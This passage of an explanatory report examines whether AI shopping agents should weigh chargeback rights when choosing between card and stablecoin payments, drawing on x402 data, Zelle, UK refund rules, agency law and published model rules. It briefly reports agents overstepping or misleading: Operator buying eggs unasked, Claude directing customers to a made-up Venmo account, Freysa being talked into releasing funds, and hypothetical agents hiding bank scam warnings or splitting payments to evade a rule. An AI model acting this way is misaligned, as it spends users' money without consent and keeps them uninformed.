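Varying where the refund terms appear would help identify the remedy. If the agent accepted too small a saving in exchange for protection unless the user mentioned refunds, adding a sentence about refunds to its instructions would largely solve the problem. If a notice on the checkout page was enough to correct the agent's choice, merchants could be required to display one. If the agent ignored both, the user would need a limit outside the model, such as a wallet that blocks irreversible payments above a certain amount.

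## Records of what agents pay with, and of earlier payment systems without chargebacks

Payment records can partly make up for the missing experiment. They show how much money has moved through each payment system, though not what an agent would have done at a different price. Most of the stablecoin payments that may come from agents are for a few cents, so a chargeback would be worth almost nothing. There are few public records of agents making purchases as large as a hotel booking.

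### x402 volumes and payment sizes

Erik Reppel, the founder of x402, said in April 2026 that the protocol carried $8,000 to $60,000 a day, mostly in USDC and mostly in payments under 10 cents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI’s money bots are here and everyone wants to handle their cash*. He expected consumers to use stablecoins for items under $5 and credit cards for more expensive ones.

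The $5 threshold makes sense given card fees. At the typical rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, a merchant pays 44.5 cents on a $5 sale, or 8.9% of the price, compared with about 3% on a $400 room. If the merchant passes the whole saving on to the buyer, and buyers recover 80% of a loss by card and 10% in stablecoins, as in the earlier invented example, then stablecoins are the better choice for the $5 item unless more than about 13% of such purchases fail. For the room, they are the better choice unless more than about 4% fail.

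Volume was still in Reppel's range four months later. Cryptopolitan (2026) reported that x402 carried 8.7 million transfers worth $367,950 in the week of August 17, its highest weekly count of 2026 at that point. That is about $52,600 a day and 4 cents per transfer. Visa reported more than $4 trillion in payments for the quarter in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), or about $500,000 a second, which is more than x402 carried in that whole week.

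The blockchain analytics company Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the end of September, according to Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reported that the total across all blockchains was more than 165 million payments and $50 million, and that 87% of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents. The largest category was model inference, which means paying for another AI model to answer a question or write code. The company Firecrawl also sells web scraping this way for a cent per query, according to *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* Firecrawl takes cards too, but with x402 an agent can buy a single query without opening an account.

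Most of the money, however, moves in larger payments. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reported in June that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value on Base. Most payments could still be tiny. For example, a thousand 4-cent payments total $40, so two $400 hotel bookings would make up 95% of the combined value.

There is some reason to doubt that those larger payments were consumer purchases, for which the loss of chargebacks would already matter. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, reports that much of the volume in the first half of 2026 went to a single payment contract (a program on the blockchain that handles payments) rather than to a broad set of merchants.

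### How much of the traffic comes from agents

A scheduled script that makes an x402 payment leaves the same record on the blockchain as an AI agent does. So does someone who pays themselves to make a service look popular, which traders call wash trading.

Speculation distorted x402's early figures. Transfers reached a record 20.1 million in a week in November 2025, during a craze for memecoins, joke tokens that people buy hoping for a quick profit. By February 2026, transactions had fallen by more than 90%, according to *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* (Hoang, 2026). The data company Artemis classed an average of 64% of transactions between November 9 and February 7 as artificial, and 90% on the worst day, according to Four Pillars. These percentages are hard for others to check because Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret so that wash traders can't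 evade it.

The dollar figures shrink in a similar way. Noah Levine, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, looked at a 30-day period for which agent payments were widely reported as $24 million. The raw total from the data company Allium Labs was about $3 million, or about $1.6 million without wash trades, according to Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases*.

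Hodge went further and tried to estimate how much of the remaining commerce came from agents. The starting point was $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Two tests then gave a range for the agents' share:

- The permissive test counted payers whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the remaining commerce, or about $1.9 million.
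- The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. This cut the share to 0.6%, or about $154,000.

Hodge put agents' current spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The strict test's total, averaged over 16 months, is close to this, while the permissive total averages about $120,000 a month. One traveller whose agent booked the $390 room every night would spend more than all the agents in Hodge's estimate combined.

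That traveller's agent wouldn't be in the estimate, though, because even the permissive test excludes payers who spend a dollar or more on average. Hodge also acknowledged that the tests may misclassify an agent as a script if it keeps buying one service at one price. The estimate is therefore useful for agents that make many small, varied purchases, but not for agents that book hotels.

The records also show how much sellers influence the choice of money. Models chose bitcoin in 36% of their answers when the Bitcoin Policy Institute asked how they would pay. But on x402, 99.6% of the value settled in USDC, which nearly every merchant in the catalogue asks for.

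### Agent purchases by card

Card payments don't appear on a public ledger, so outsiders depend on what the card companies disclose. In October 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said agentic commerce "remains very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business.

 

Visa processed 281 billion transactions over the year but didn't disclose how many were started by agents, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). In April, American Express executive Luke Gebb told Fortune (2026) that there had "probably been as many press releases" about agentic commerce as transactions.

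Hobart-Williams reported the best available figure, an estimate that Mastercard cited in July. Purchases made through AI agents were an estimated 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, so the average agent purchase was half the size of an ordinary one. If online sales worldwide are about $6 trillion a year, 0.2% is $12 billion, more than 200 times the total value of all x402 payments since it began.

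But the two figures measure different things. The estimate covers every payment method, and "agent-mediated" may include purchases that a person approved at checkout. Fintech Brain Food's *Agents will use cards first. Then stablecoins* argues that most of what people call agentic commerce is still a human buying something "with extra steps". Purchases that an agent chose and paid for without a person's approval may be only a small part of the $12 billion.

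If agents made a large share of their payments by card, that wouldn't show that they value chargebacks either. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's head of growth, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most people don't have a stablecoin wallet. Their agents couldn't pay in stablecoins without one.

### Forecasts that agents would abandon cards

On February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a thought exercise set in 2028. In it, AI agents that search around the clock for ways to save their users money switch to stablecoins to avoid the 2–3% interchange fee. "Once agents controlled the transaction, they went looking for bigger paperclips," Citrini wrote, as quoted in Benzinga's *Mastercard In Crosshairs* (2026). The paperclips allude to a thought experiment about a machine that pursues one goal at the expense of everything else.

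The next day, Visa's shares fell 4.5%, Mastercard's 5.7% and American Express's 7.2%, according to Parameter. The scenario also described AI destroying office jobs, and fear of that may have caused part of the fall. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) attributed that morning's losses to fear that fewer well-paid workers would mean less spending on travel and luxuries, not to doubts about electronic payments.

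The pattern of losses fits both explanations. American Express depends on wealthy customers, but it also keeps the merchant fees on its own cards, whereas Visa passes interchange fees on to banks. Bloomberg Government's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) reported that the selloff faded within two weeks. The selloff shows what worried investors, but it is not evidence of how agents will pay.

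The agent in Citrini's scenario minimizes cost, like the agent in the earlier theory, but the scenario leaves out the price difference that would make it switch to stablecoins. The merchant pays interchange, so the traveller saves nothing by switching unless the merchant charges less for stablecoin payments than for card payments. Agents would leave cards in large numbers only if merchants offered stablecoin discounts or card surcharges and users gave their agents wallets.

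Most other forecasters expect cards to keep consumer purchases:

- Crone Consulting predicts that crypto will account for 1% to 5% of the value of retail sales by 2030, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.
- Christian Catalini, an MIT professor who helped create Meta's abandoned stablecoin, told the same newspaper that the idea was "overhyped" and that existing payment companies would probably dominate.
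- Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said that "cards will prevail", partly because buyers need a way to challenge what software has bought, as reported in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power Agentic Commerce*.
- Cosmo Jiang of the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital expects the opposite for agents that act without human approval, and thinks such agents are more likely to pick stablecoins.

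Miebach and Jiang each predict success for what their own company sells or invests in. Companies' actions may be better evidence. Skyfire, a start-up that helps agents pay, added Visa to its platform, and there were discussions about adding traditional payment methods to x402, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Mastercard, meanwhile, launched a service for very small, frequent payments between machines, which can settle over several kinds of payment rail. Both sides seem to be preparing for the division Reppel described, with cards for large purchases and other systems for tiny ones.

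A hobbyist whose program sells financial data for a fraction of a cent per request may have no company and no terms of service, and a card processor that accepted this seller would have to take on the risk of refunds. The Philadelphia Inquirer concluded that the choice for such sellers may be "stablecoins or nothing".

Wider use of stablecoins would also not always reduce consumer protection. Fintech Brain Food predicts that agents will start with virtual cards, which are card numbers with a spending cap or a single permitted merchant. Card companies would then use stablecoins to settle with each other. The traveller would still pay by card and could still dispute the charge.

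### Money that agents have lost or misdirected

Few public cases include enough detail to trace the money. The table separates a consumer purchase, a business experiment, and crypto projects whose owners deliberately gave an agent its own wallet.

| Case | Setting | Payment rail | Amount | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs, 2025 | Consumer purchase | Credit card | $31.43 | None reported |
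| Claude's office shop, 2025 | Business experiment | Venmo | Not published | Not published |
| Freysa, 2024 | Crypto contest | Blockchain transfer | About $47,000 | None, by design |
| AIxbt, 2025 | Crypto trading agent | Blockchain transfer | About $100,000 | None reported |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | Crypto trading agent | Blockchain transfer | Tokens worth $450,000 | None reported |

The egg purchase is the closest case to the hotel booking. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart, using a card stored there, for $31.43 including fees and tip. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed. A chargeback might not have helped, since the shop filled the order it received.

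Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop for its staff. For a while, Claude told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. Claude was the seller's agent here, and a seller's agent could misdirect a traveller in the same way even if the traveller's own agent was working properly.

Freysa was a game in which people paid for each attempt to talk an agent into releasing the money in its wallet, which its makers had told it never to do. The 482nd attempt succeeded. AIxbt, described earlier, lost money to an attacker, and Lobstar Wilde, also described earlier, lost money through its own mistake. The $450,000 figure is based on the market price of a thinly traded token, and anyone selling that many tokens at once would probably get much less.

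None of these five cases involved an agent losing money because it had picked a cheaper, less protected payment method. The list also overrepresents crypto, because anyone can see a large blockchain transfer, while a bank has no reason to announce that it refunded a customer for an agent's mistake. So the cases show that irreversible payments make an agent's errors expensive, but they can't show how often agents make such errors.

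### Zelle

People have used fast payments without chargebacks for years, so there is a much larger record of what happens when these payments go wrong. Zelle, a US service that several of the largest banks own through Early Warning Services, started in 2017. A customer enters a phone number or email address in a banking app, and the money reaches the recipient's account within minutes, usually without a fee. The sender can't cancel a payment to someone who has already enrolled in Zelle. Customers sent about $1 trillion through the service in 2024.

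As with other bank transfers, Regulation E protects Zelle customers when a thief sends money from their account, but generally not when a fraudster persuades them to send it themselves. Fraudsters therefore pose as a bank's security department, a landlord or a seller of concert tickets to get victims to make the transfer.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office collected figures on Zelle payments from the banks in 2022. Three banks reported 35,848 cases over 18 months in which customers said someone had tricked them into paying, with losses of $25.9 million. The banks repaid $2.9 million, or about 11%. That is close to the 10% recovery share assumed for stablecoins in the earlier examples, even though both the sender and the recipient of a Zelle payment have bank accounts and have passed identity checks.

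Customers had trouble getting their money back even where the law gave them a right to a refund. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had reimbursed 38% of the Zelle payments that customers disputed as unauthorized in 2023, down from 62% in 2019. These figures suggest that a legal right to a refund protects customers less than its wording implies when the bank decides who qualifies. They don't prove that the banks broke the law, since some customers dispute payments they had authorized.

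In June 2023, Zelle changed its own rules to require banks to refund victims of some impostor scams, such as those in which the caller claims to be from the bank or the government. Payments remained as fast and final as before. A buyer whose concert tickets never arrived still had no general right to a refund.

The CFPB sued Early Warning Services and the three banks in December 2024, alleging that the banks' customers had lost more than $870 million over Zelle's lifetime. It dropped the case in March 2025, after a change of administration, and New York's attorney general brought a similar suit in August 2025. Early Warning Services rejects the allegations and says that customers report fraud or scams on well under 0.1% of payments. Both figures could be right, because Zelle handles a trillion dollars a year and even a tiny share of that is a lot of money.

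### The UK's mandatory refunds

The United Kingdom had the same problem with Faster Payments, its instant bank transfer system. The British call it "authorised push payment" fraud because the victim sends the money instead of a thief taking it. According to the banking trade body UK Finance, about two-thirds of the 232,429 cases in 2023 were purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for something that never arrives, much like a failed hotel booking. The average loss in a purchase scam was about £550.

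From 2019, most large banks followed a voluntary code under which they refunded blameless victims. Each bank judged for itself who was blameless, so one bank could refund a victim in full while another refunded nothing to someone who fell for the same trick. In 2022, TSB refunded 91% of its customers' losses and Allied Irish Bank 10%, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

The regulator required refunds for payments made on or after October 7, 2024. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, though it can pause that period to investigate. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Neither the excess nor the negligence exception applies to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The £85,000 limit covers more than 99% of claims by number.

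The receiving bank then reimburses the victim's bank for half. Suppose someone sends £1,000 to a fake holiday-let company. The victim's bank deducts the £100 excess and pays the victim £900, and the bank that held the fraudster's account contributes £450 of that. The refund is a new payment that the two banks fund whether or not they catch the fraudster, and the original transfer is never reversed.

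Victims got back 62% of their losses in 2023, according to UK Finance. In the first nine months of the new rule, banks refunded about 88% of the losses it covered, according to the regulator. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because the 2023 figure includes international transfers and other losses that the rule doesn't cover.

The effect on fraud is much less clear. The number of cases fell by 20% in 2024 and losses fell by 2%, to £450.7 million, but the rule applied only to the last three months of that year. Banks may have tightened their checks in anticipation. In the first half of 2025, cases fell by another 8% compared with a year earlier, while losses rose by 12%, largely because of investment scams. The falling number of cases gives little support to critics' warnings that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. It doesn't show that the rule reduced fraud either,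 because banks, phone companies and online platforms were all changing their defences at the same time.

### Applying a refund rule to agents' payments

The British rule shows that a fast, final payment system can still offer refunds if someone other than the payer has to fund them. It also gives the receiving bank a reason to care who opens its accounts, just as chargebacks give an acquirer a reason to care which merchants it accepts. Zelle checked the identities of both payers and recipients, but receiving banks didn't have to fund refunds, and most deceived customers got no money back.

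A similar rule could work for stablecoins that a regulated company holds for its customers, since a regulator could order the company to pay refunds. It would be much harder to apply the rule to payments between self-custodied wallets, because there is no institution at either end to pay.

Refund rules designed for people also work badly for small payments. With a £100 excess, nothing would be refunded on a 4-cent data query, and investigating the claim would cost far more than the query. Losing a few cents hardly matters, but the excess would take roughly a third of the refund on the $390 room.

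The greater difference is that the victims of Zelle and Faster Payments fraud, who chose the payment system themselves, were lied to about who would receive the money. When an agent picks a cheaper payment system, the seller may be honest, and the British rule doesn't cover disputes with genuine sellers. A rule that covered them would have to work more like a chargeback, and the merchant's side would have to bear the cost it had hoped to avoid by leaving the card network.

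Agents could also weaken the scam warnings that British banks rely on. A banking app may warn a customer that a payment looks like a scam and let them choose whether to continue, and ignoring a specific warning can count towards a finding of gross negligence. An agent might dismiss the warning without showing it to the customer. The bank could then argue that the customer had ignored the warning, even though the customer never saw it.

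## Arguments and surveys on whether agents should weigh protections nobody mentioned

A refund rule like the British one covers deceived customers even if they never thought about refunds. Where no such rule exists, the traveller's protection depends on how the agent pays. Should the agent consider a right that the traveller never mentioned when it chooses a payment method?

### The case for weighing them

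The Consumer Bankers Association argues that the drawback of a payment method with fewer legal protections may not be apparent when the consumer gives the instruction, so the consumer "would not know to prioritize this at the outset". The traveller's silence is therefore weak evidence that they don't care about the protections. Someone who has paid by card for twenty years has mostly compared prices that all came with a right to dispute the charge. When this person asks for the lowest total price, they probably don't mean to give up that right to save $10.

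A human agent couldn't take the instruction so literally. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, agents must read instructions as a reasonable person in their position would, given what they know about the aims of the principal, the person they act for. They also owe duties of loyalty, care and disclosure, each of which applies differently to the hotel booking.

Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit. An agent with a conflict of interest generally needs the principal's informed consent. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of a home buyer's agent who must tell the buyer that someone else will pay the agent. A developer who secretly earns a commission on stablecoin bookings would breach this duty. The duty does little about an agent that has no such commission and takes "lowest" literally.

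The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. A competent human travel agent would read the cancellation terms before paying, and would probably notice that one of the two prices came with no way to dispute the charge. The duty of disclosure requires a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. This duty fits the booking best because it leaves the decision with the traveller. The human agent would tell the traveller that the room is $10 cheaper in stablecoins but that the bank couldn't get the money back, and then wait for an answer.

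The association also quotes a Washington statute that requires agents to follow the principal's "reasonable expectations to the extent actually known by the agent" and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. Under this rule, an agent that doesn't know what the traveller expects about refunds would have to work out which payment is better for them. The statute is part of the state's law on powers of attorney, the documents by which people authorize someone else to manage their affairs, though the white paper presents it as a rule for Washington agents in general. Agents with powers of attorney often act for someone who is ill or away, so the statute is a better model for software that books rooms overnight than for software that could message the traveller and get a reply in a minute.

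None of these duties binds the software itself, which US law doesn't currently treat as a legal agent, but they describe what people expect from someone who acts for them. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks consumers may reasonably assume that a payment agent is a fiduciary, with a legal duty to put their interests first. Companies that market their software as an "agent" encourage that assumption.

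Another argument concerns scale. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that conduct that is harmless when humans do it may be harmful when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale, and gives the manipulation of financial markets as an example. The same could be true of payments. A traveller who gives up a chargeback for $10 hurts nobody else, but if millions of agents do it routinely, dishonest sellers gain many more customers who can't reverse a payment.

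### The case against, and the replies

The traveller asked for the lowest price. An agent that pays $400 has spent $10 of the traveller's money on protection the traveller didn't order, and the traveller may never find out, because the $400 confirmation doesn't mention the $390 offer. People often turn down extended warranties and travel insurance, and often sensibly. An agent that buys protection without asking is paternalistic, and hiding the purchase makes this worse.

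Supporters of weighing protections can reply that a literal agent's choice is hidden too, since a traveller who gets a confirmation for $390 doesn't see the right they lost. But a traveller who dislikes what a literal agent did can trace the result to their own words and change them. If the agent privately adjusts for what it thinks they need, they can't predict what it will do next time. The paternalism objection is therefore a good argument against weighing protections in secret, but a much weaker one against weighing them and telling the traveller.

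But telling the traveller may not be enough. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium noted that many consumers can't judge whether a disclosed conflict of interest affects them, and the association adds that people may agree to compromises without understanding the disadvantage. For example, someone who has never needed a refund may not see why "This payment is final" matters.

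Protection also costs money. In the earlier example of a seller that fails on 0.5% of bookings, the agent gave up protection worth $1.40 for an $8 discount. Someone who books twenty such rooms a year through an agent that always pays by card would be $132 worse off on average. That loss comes from the fixed preference for cards, since an agent that weighed the protection against the discount would take the discount.

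Critics can object that weighing a protection requires an estimate of how often the seller fails, and the agent often won't have a good one. If it guesses 3% when the true rate is 0.5%, it pays by card and loses the discount unnecessarily. But an agent that follows its instructions literally in effect values the protection at zero, and for a $400 room, a rough guess will usually be more accurate than zero.

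Asking the traveller avoids guessing but interrupts them. An agent that makes 30 purchases a week and asks about each one would ask 1,560 questions a year. OpenAI (2025) warned in an earlier edition of the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. They would then approve the risky payment too. However, most purchases need no question, since many are tiny or can be paid for in only one way, and one answer can cover a whole class of later purchases.

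The remaining objection is that agents that prefer cards by default would weaken competition, because merchants would gain little by offering discounts for other payment methods. Card fees would then stay in everybody's prices, which would benefit the banks that warn about unprotected payments. A fair default would have to favor any payment with recourse, so that a stablecoin payment held in escrow or a bank transfer covered by a refund rule could also qualify. Even then, a new payment system has no record of successful refunds for an agent to examine, and it will never build one if cautious agents all avoid it for that reason.

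Literal obedience also favors some payment systems over others. Some symposium participants feared a "race to the bottom", and one noted that new networks may want to limit what their members owe consumers to attract AI companies and merchants. If agents ignore protection, a network that charges higher fees to cover refunds would lose business to one that refunds nobody, even if most users would have preferred to pay the difference.

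### Breaking the law, creating a liability and giving up a right

An agent told to "avoid legal problems" would need to treat three ways of paying for the same room differently. It might pay an address that belongs to a company on the US sanctions list, which is illegal. It might sell the traveller's ether at a gain to fund the payment, which is lawful but leaves the traveller with tax to report. Or it might pay lawfully from a stablecoin balance and give up only the chargeback.

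Under "Law-Following AI", a 2025 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, the agent should refuse to pay the sanctioned hotel, however cheap the room is. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes the proposal, developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the user. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on agency law, which assumes that human agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law". Without that obligation, people could profit from a crime by sending someone else to commit it.

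What the agent should do is less clear when it can't tell who owns the address. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. Civil penalties for sanctions violations don't depend on intent, so a law-following agent would have to screen the address itself or pay through a service that does.

Refusing would make little sense for the sale of ether, which is legal. But the traveller can't report a sale they don't know about, so an agent that keeps quiet may cause them to file an incorrect tax return. The case for telling the traveller is therefore stronger here than for the chargeback, where not knowing may cost them money but doesn't lead them to break the law.

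"Law-Following AI" doesn't settle the chargeback case. No law requires the traveller to keep the right to dispute a charge, so an agent that obeyed every law could use either payment method. The proposal is mainly about protecting other people and the public from what a user might order an agent to do, whereas a chargeback protects the user from the seller. The proposal would apply to the booking only if the law gave AI agents a duty of care towards their users, like the one human agents have. Even then, a traveller who understood the risk could agree to the cheaper method.

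### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The two developers have published rules that cover unstated goals, though neither set gives a single clear answer for the hotel booking.

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might react to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and raise these when appropriate. It shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision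 as a decision the user has made.

For the traveller, this suggests that the agent should point out that paying $390 means losing the chargeback. It shouldn't silently pay $390, or silently pay $400 because it predicts that the traveller would want a chargeback. The model must decide whether a $10 difference makes raising the matter "appropriate".

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a more specific rule in the new edition. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. This case is easy because changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't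 teach the model what to do when the choice is difficult. One difficult case is a genuine hotel offering 2.5% off for a final payment.

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI was more concrete about side effects. It told models to minimize them, "especially irreversible ones", and counted buying tickets among them. If an agent was unsure of the user's goals, it was supposed to minimize the irreversible costs of a possible misunderstanding. This seems to favour paying by card, but in the same edition OpenAI also preferred actions the model could easily reverse itself to those the user would have to reverse. A traveller has to contact the card issuer to get a chargeback, while an agent can often cancel a room with free cancellation on its own. On that reading, a cancellable room paid for in stablecoins might be better than a non-refundable one paid for by card, provided the seller keeps its promise to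 refund the money.

In a 2025 example from OpenAI, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. In the approved reply, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for confirmation, but it doesn't ask whether the bookings should be refundable. Ordinary users can hardly be expected to remember refunds if the people who write the rules for careful agents can leave them out of an approved reply.

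In the new edition, OpenAI moved the side-effects principle from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, according to Mowshowitz. Users can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly. "Pay the cheapest way, I don't care about refunds" would be explicit enough, but "Find the lowest total price" probably isn't, so the preference for reversible actions should still apply. Under the 2025 edition, developers could override user-level rules too, which matters if a developer earns a commission on stablecoin payments. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not revenue. The 2025 text of that rule covered revenue for OpenAI and other makers of language models, and didn't mention a shopping app's commission.

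Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect unstated standards that people would want met even if they wouldn't think to list them. Being able to recover $400 paid to a hotel that doesn't exist looks like such a standard. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information the user would want, and to say when a plan seems mistaken while leaving the decision to the user.

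Anthropic recognizes that stopping to wait for a human slows down long tasks. It suggests that Claude find ways to ask the user questions while continuing to work, or make choices that are clear and reversible. It asks Claude to be especially careful just before a potentially destructive action. A $390 payment for a room is final, but it isn't destructive in the way deleting a company's database is. So Claude would have good reason to mention the lost chargeback, but less reason to halt the booking until the traveller replied.

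These rules describe what the companies want, and a model may behave differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. The experiments described earlier also suggest a gap, since agents in them rarely asked about missing constraints.

### What surveys can and can't settle

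Choosing a default would be easy if nearly everyone wanted to keep chargebacks, or if hardly anyone did, but the available surveys mostly don't measure how many people want to keep them.

The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2025 study by Boston Consulting Group, a firm that advises companies on subjects such as agentic commerce. In the study, 81% of consumers expected to use AI in their shopping, and 42% would let AI shop entirely on their behalf in at least one product category. The association gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. The 42% is hard to interpret because "at least one" covers both people who would let an agent reorder dish soap and people who would let it book every holiday. It also doesn't measure attitudes to payment rails, since someone might let an agent choose a hotel and still assume that it will pay with their usual card.

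A July 2022 survey of 6,034 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, offers indirect evidence of what people know about these protections. Among users of PayPal, Venmo, Zelle and Cash App, 13% said they had sent someone money and later realized it was a scam. The question was about experience rather than knowledge, but the result suggests that most users of these services haven't yet had to find out, after losing money to a scam, what the services will refund.

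Banks have also made claims about consumers' attitudes. In September 2026, a group of global banks published principles that warned of safety risks in agentic commerce. The trade publication PYMNTS covered them in *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The banks may well be right that consumers are unsure, but they hope to be the trusted party in these purchases, so their claim is weaker evidence than an independent survey would be.

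The fifteen people who acted as shoppers for Shimizu and colleagues gave more relevant answers, because they judged particular purchases. But they are too few to represent consumers in general, and none had to choose between a refund right and a lower price.

A survey that asks a representative sample what discount they would want for giving up the right to a chargeback would help much more, but no such survey is easy to find. It could offer everyone a $400 hotel room by card, or the same room for less with a payment that can't be reversed, and vary the discount from $2 to $40. Half the sample would see only the two prices and the names of the payment methods. The other half would also read a short explanation of what happens under each method if the hotel turns out to be closed. With 1,000 people in each half, the survey could detect a difference of about five percentage points in how many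 took the discount.

A large difference would show that many people give up the right only because they don't know about it, which would support the case for weighing it. If the two halves gave similar answers, the charge of paternalism would look much stronger. But people answering a survey aren't spending their own money, so they may say they would pay for protection that they would skip at a real checkout.

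### Four candidate answers

An agent could follow the instruction literally and pay $390. This makes its behavior predictable and suits people who know what they are giving up. It is also right for very small purchases, where the protection is worth almost nothing. It works worst for people who have never heard of a chargeback and can't afford to lose the money, who are also the least likely to mention refunds in their instructions.

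If the agent protects by default, it pays $400 unless the traveller has said otherwise. People who want the discount then have to ask for it, instead of people who want protection having to ask for that. The first group is more likely to ask, because anyone who regularly pays in stablecoins knows that the option exists. The default needs an exemption for small purchases and some limit on what the agent may spend on protection. Otherwise the agent would turn down a 20% discount from a hotel chain with an excellent record.

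Asking the traveller is worthwhile when the answer could change the choice. The price of the room is a poor guide to this, which is a problem for the compromise of asking only when the stakes are high. Suppose again that the discount is $8, that the card recovers 70 percentage points more of any loss, and that 2% of bookings at this site fail. For a traveller who can bear the loss of $400, the protection is worth $5.60, so the discount is the better deal. If the loss would harm the traveller three times as much, the protection is worth $16.80 and the card is better.

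If the agent thinks both kinds of traveller are equally likely, its best guess is the card. That guess is wrong half the time, and each wrong guess costs $2.40, so the average loss is $1.20. Asking takes a minute of the traveller's time, worth 33 cents at $20 an hour, so the agent should ask. If 5% of bookings fail, the protection is worth $14 to one traveller and $42 to the other, so both should pay by card. Asking would then waste their time, even though the risk is higher.

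The agent could also ask once and remember the answer. Under OpenAI's new rules, as Cornelißen describes them, a model shouldn't store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, so the agent would need to ask about future bookings as well as tonight's.

Under "disclose and proceed", the agent chooses a payment method, completes the booking, and then tells the traveller what it did and why. This avoids the delay of asking first and the secrecy that makes paternalism objectionable. How well it works depends on which payment method the agent uses first. If it pays in stablecoins, the traveller learns about the right to a chargeback only after losing it. If it books a cancellable room by card and reports that the same room costs $10 less in stablecoins, the traveller can still cancel and rebook at the lower price while the offer lasts. If the room is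 non-refundable, the traveller can't change the payment afterwards with either method, so the agent would have to ask before paying.

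## Designs for telling an agent which protections to keep

Whichever default a developer picks, a user who cares about refunds needs to give the agent an instruction it can follow. "Keep my refund rights if they're worth it" leaves the agent to decide what they're worth. The user could instead set a hard rule, rank protection above price, state how much extra they would pay for protection, or tell the agent to ask. Each method works for only some purchases.

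### Four ways to specify the wish

A hard rule might require the agent to pay amounts above $20 only by a method with refund rights. Simple code can check that the agent follows the rule, and the traveller can predict the result. In the hotel example, the agent would pay the $400 by card.

But an agent or a seller can follow the wording of this rule and still defeat its purpose. The booking site could split the $390 into 20 payments of $19.50. The agent could use a credit card to buy $390 of stablecoins and send them to the site, which may leave the traveller without a claim if the hotel is shut. Or the site could print "full refund guaranteed" next to the stablecoin price, and the agent could count this as a refund right. Better definitions would close these loopholes, but the rule would still be rigid. For example, the agent couldn't buy a $25 dataset from a seller that takes only stablecoins,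 however reliable the seller was.

An agent given a ranking of payment methods by refund rights picks the highest-ranked method available, however large the discount on the others, and uses price only to break ties. If a room costs $400 by debit card and $520 by credit card, the agent pays the extra $120, because US law gives credit card users stronger rights against merchants. A seller who knows about the ranking can raise the credit card price, and the agent will pay it. The user also has to supply the ranking, and it isn't obvious whether a debit card should rank above an escrow account. A cap on the extra cost, say 3%, prevents the worst results, but it requires the user to decide how much to pay for protection, which the ranking alone did not.

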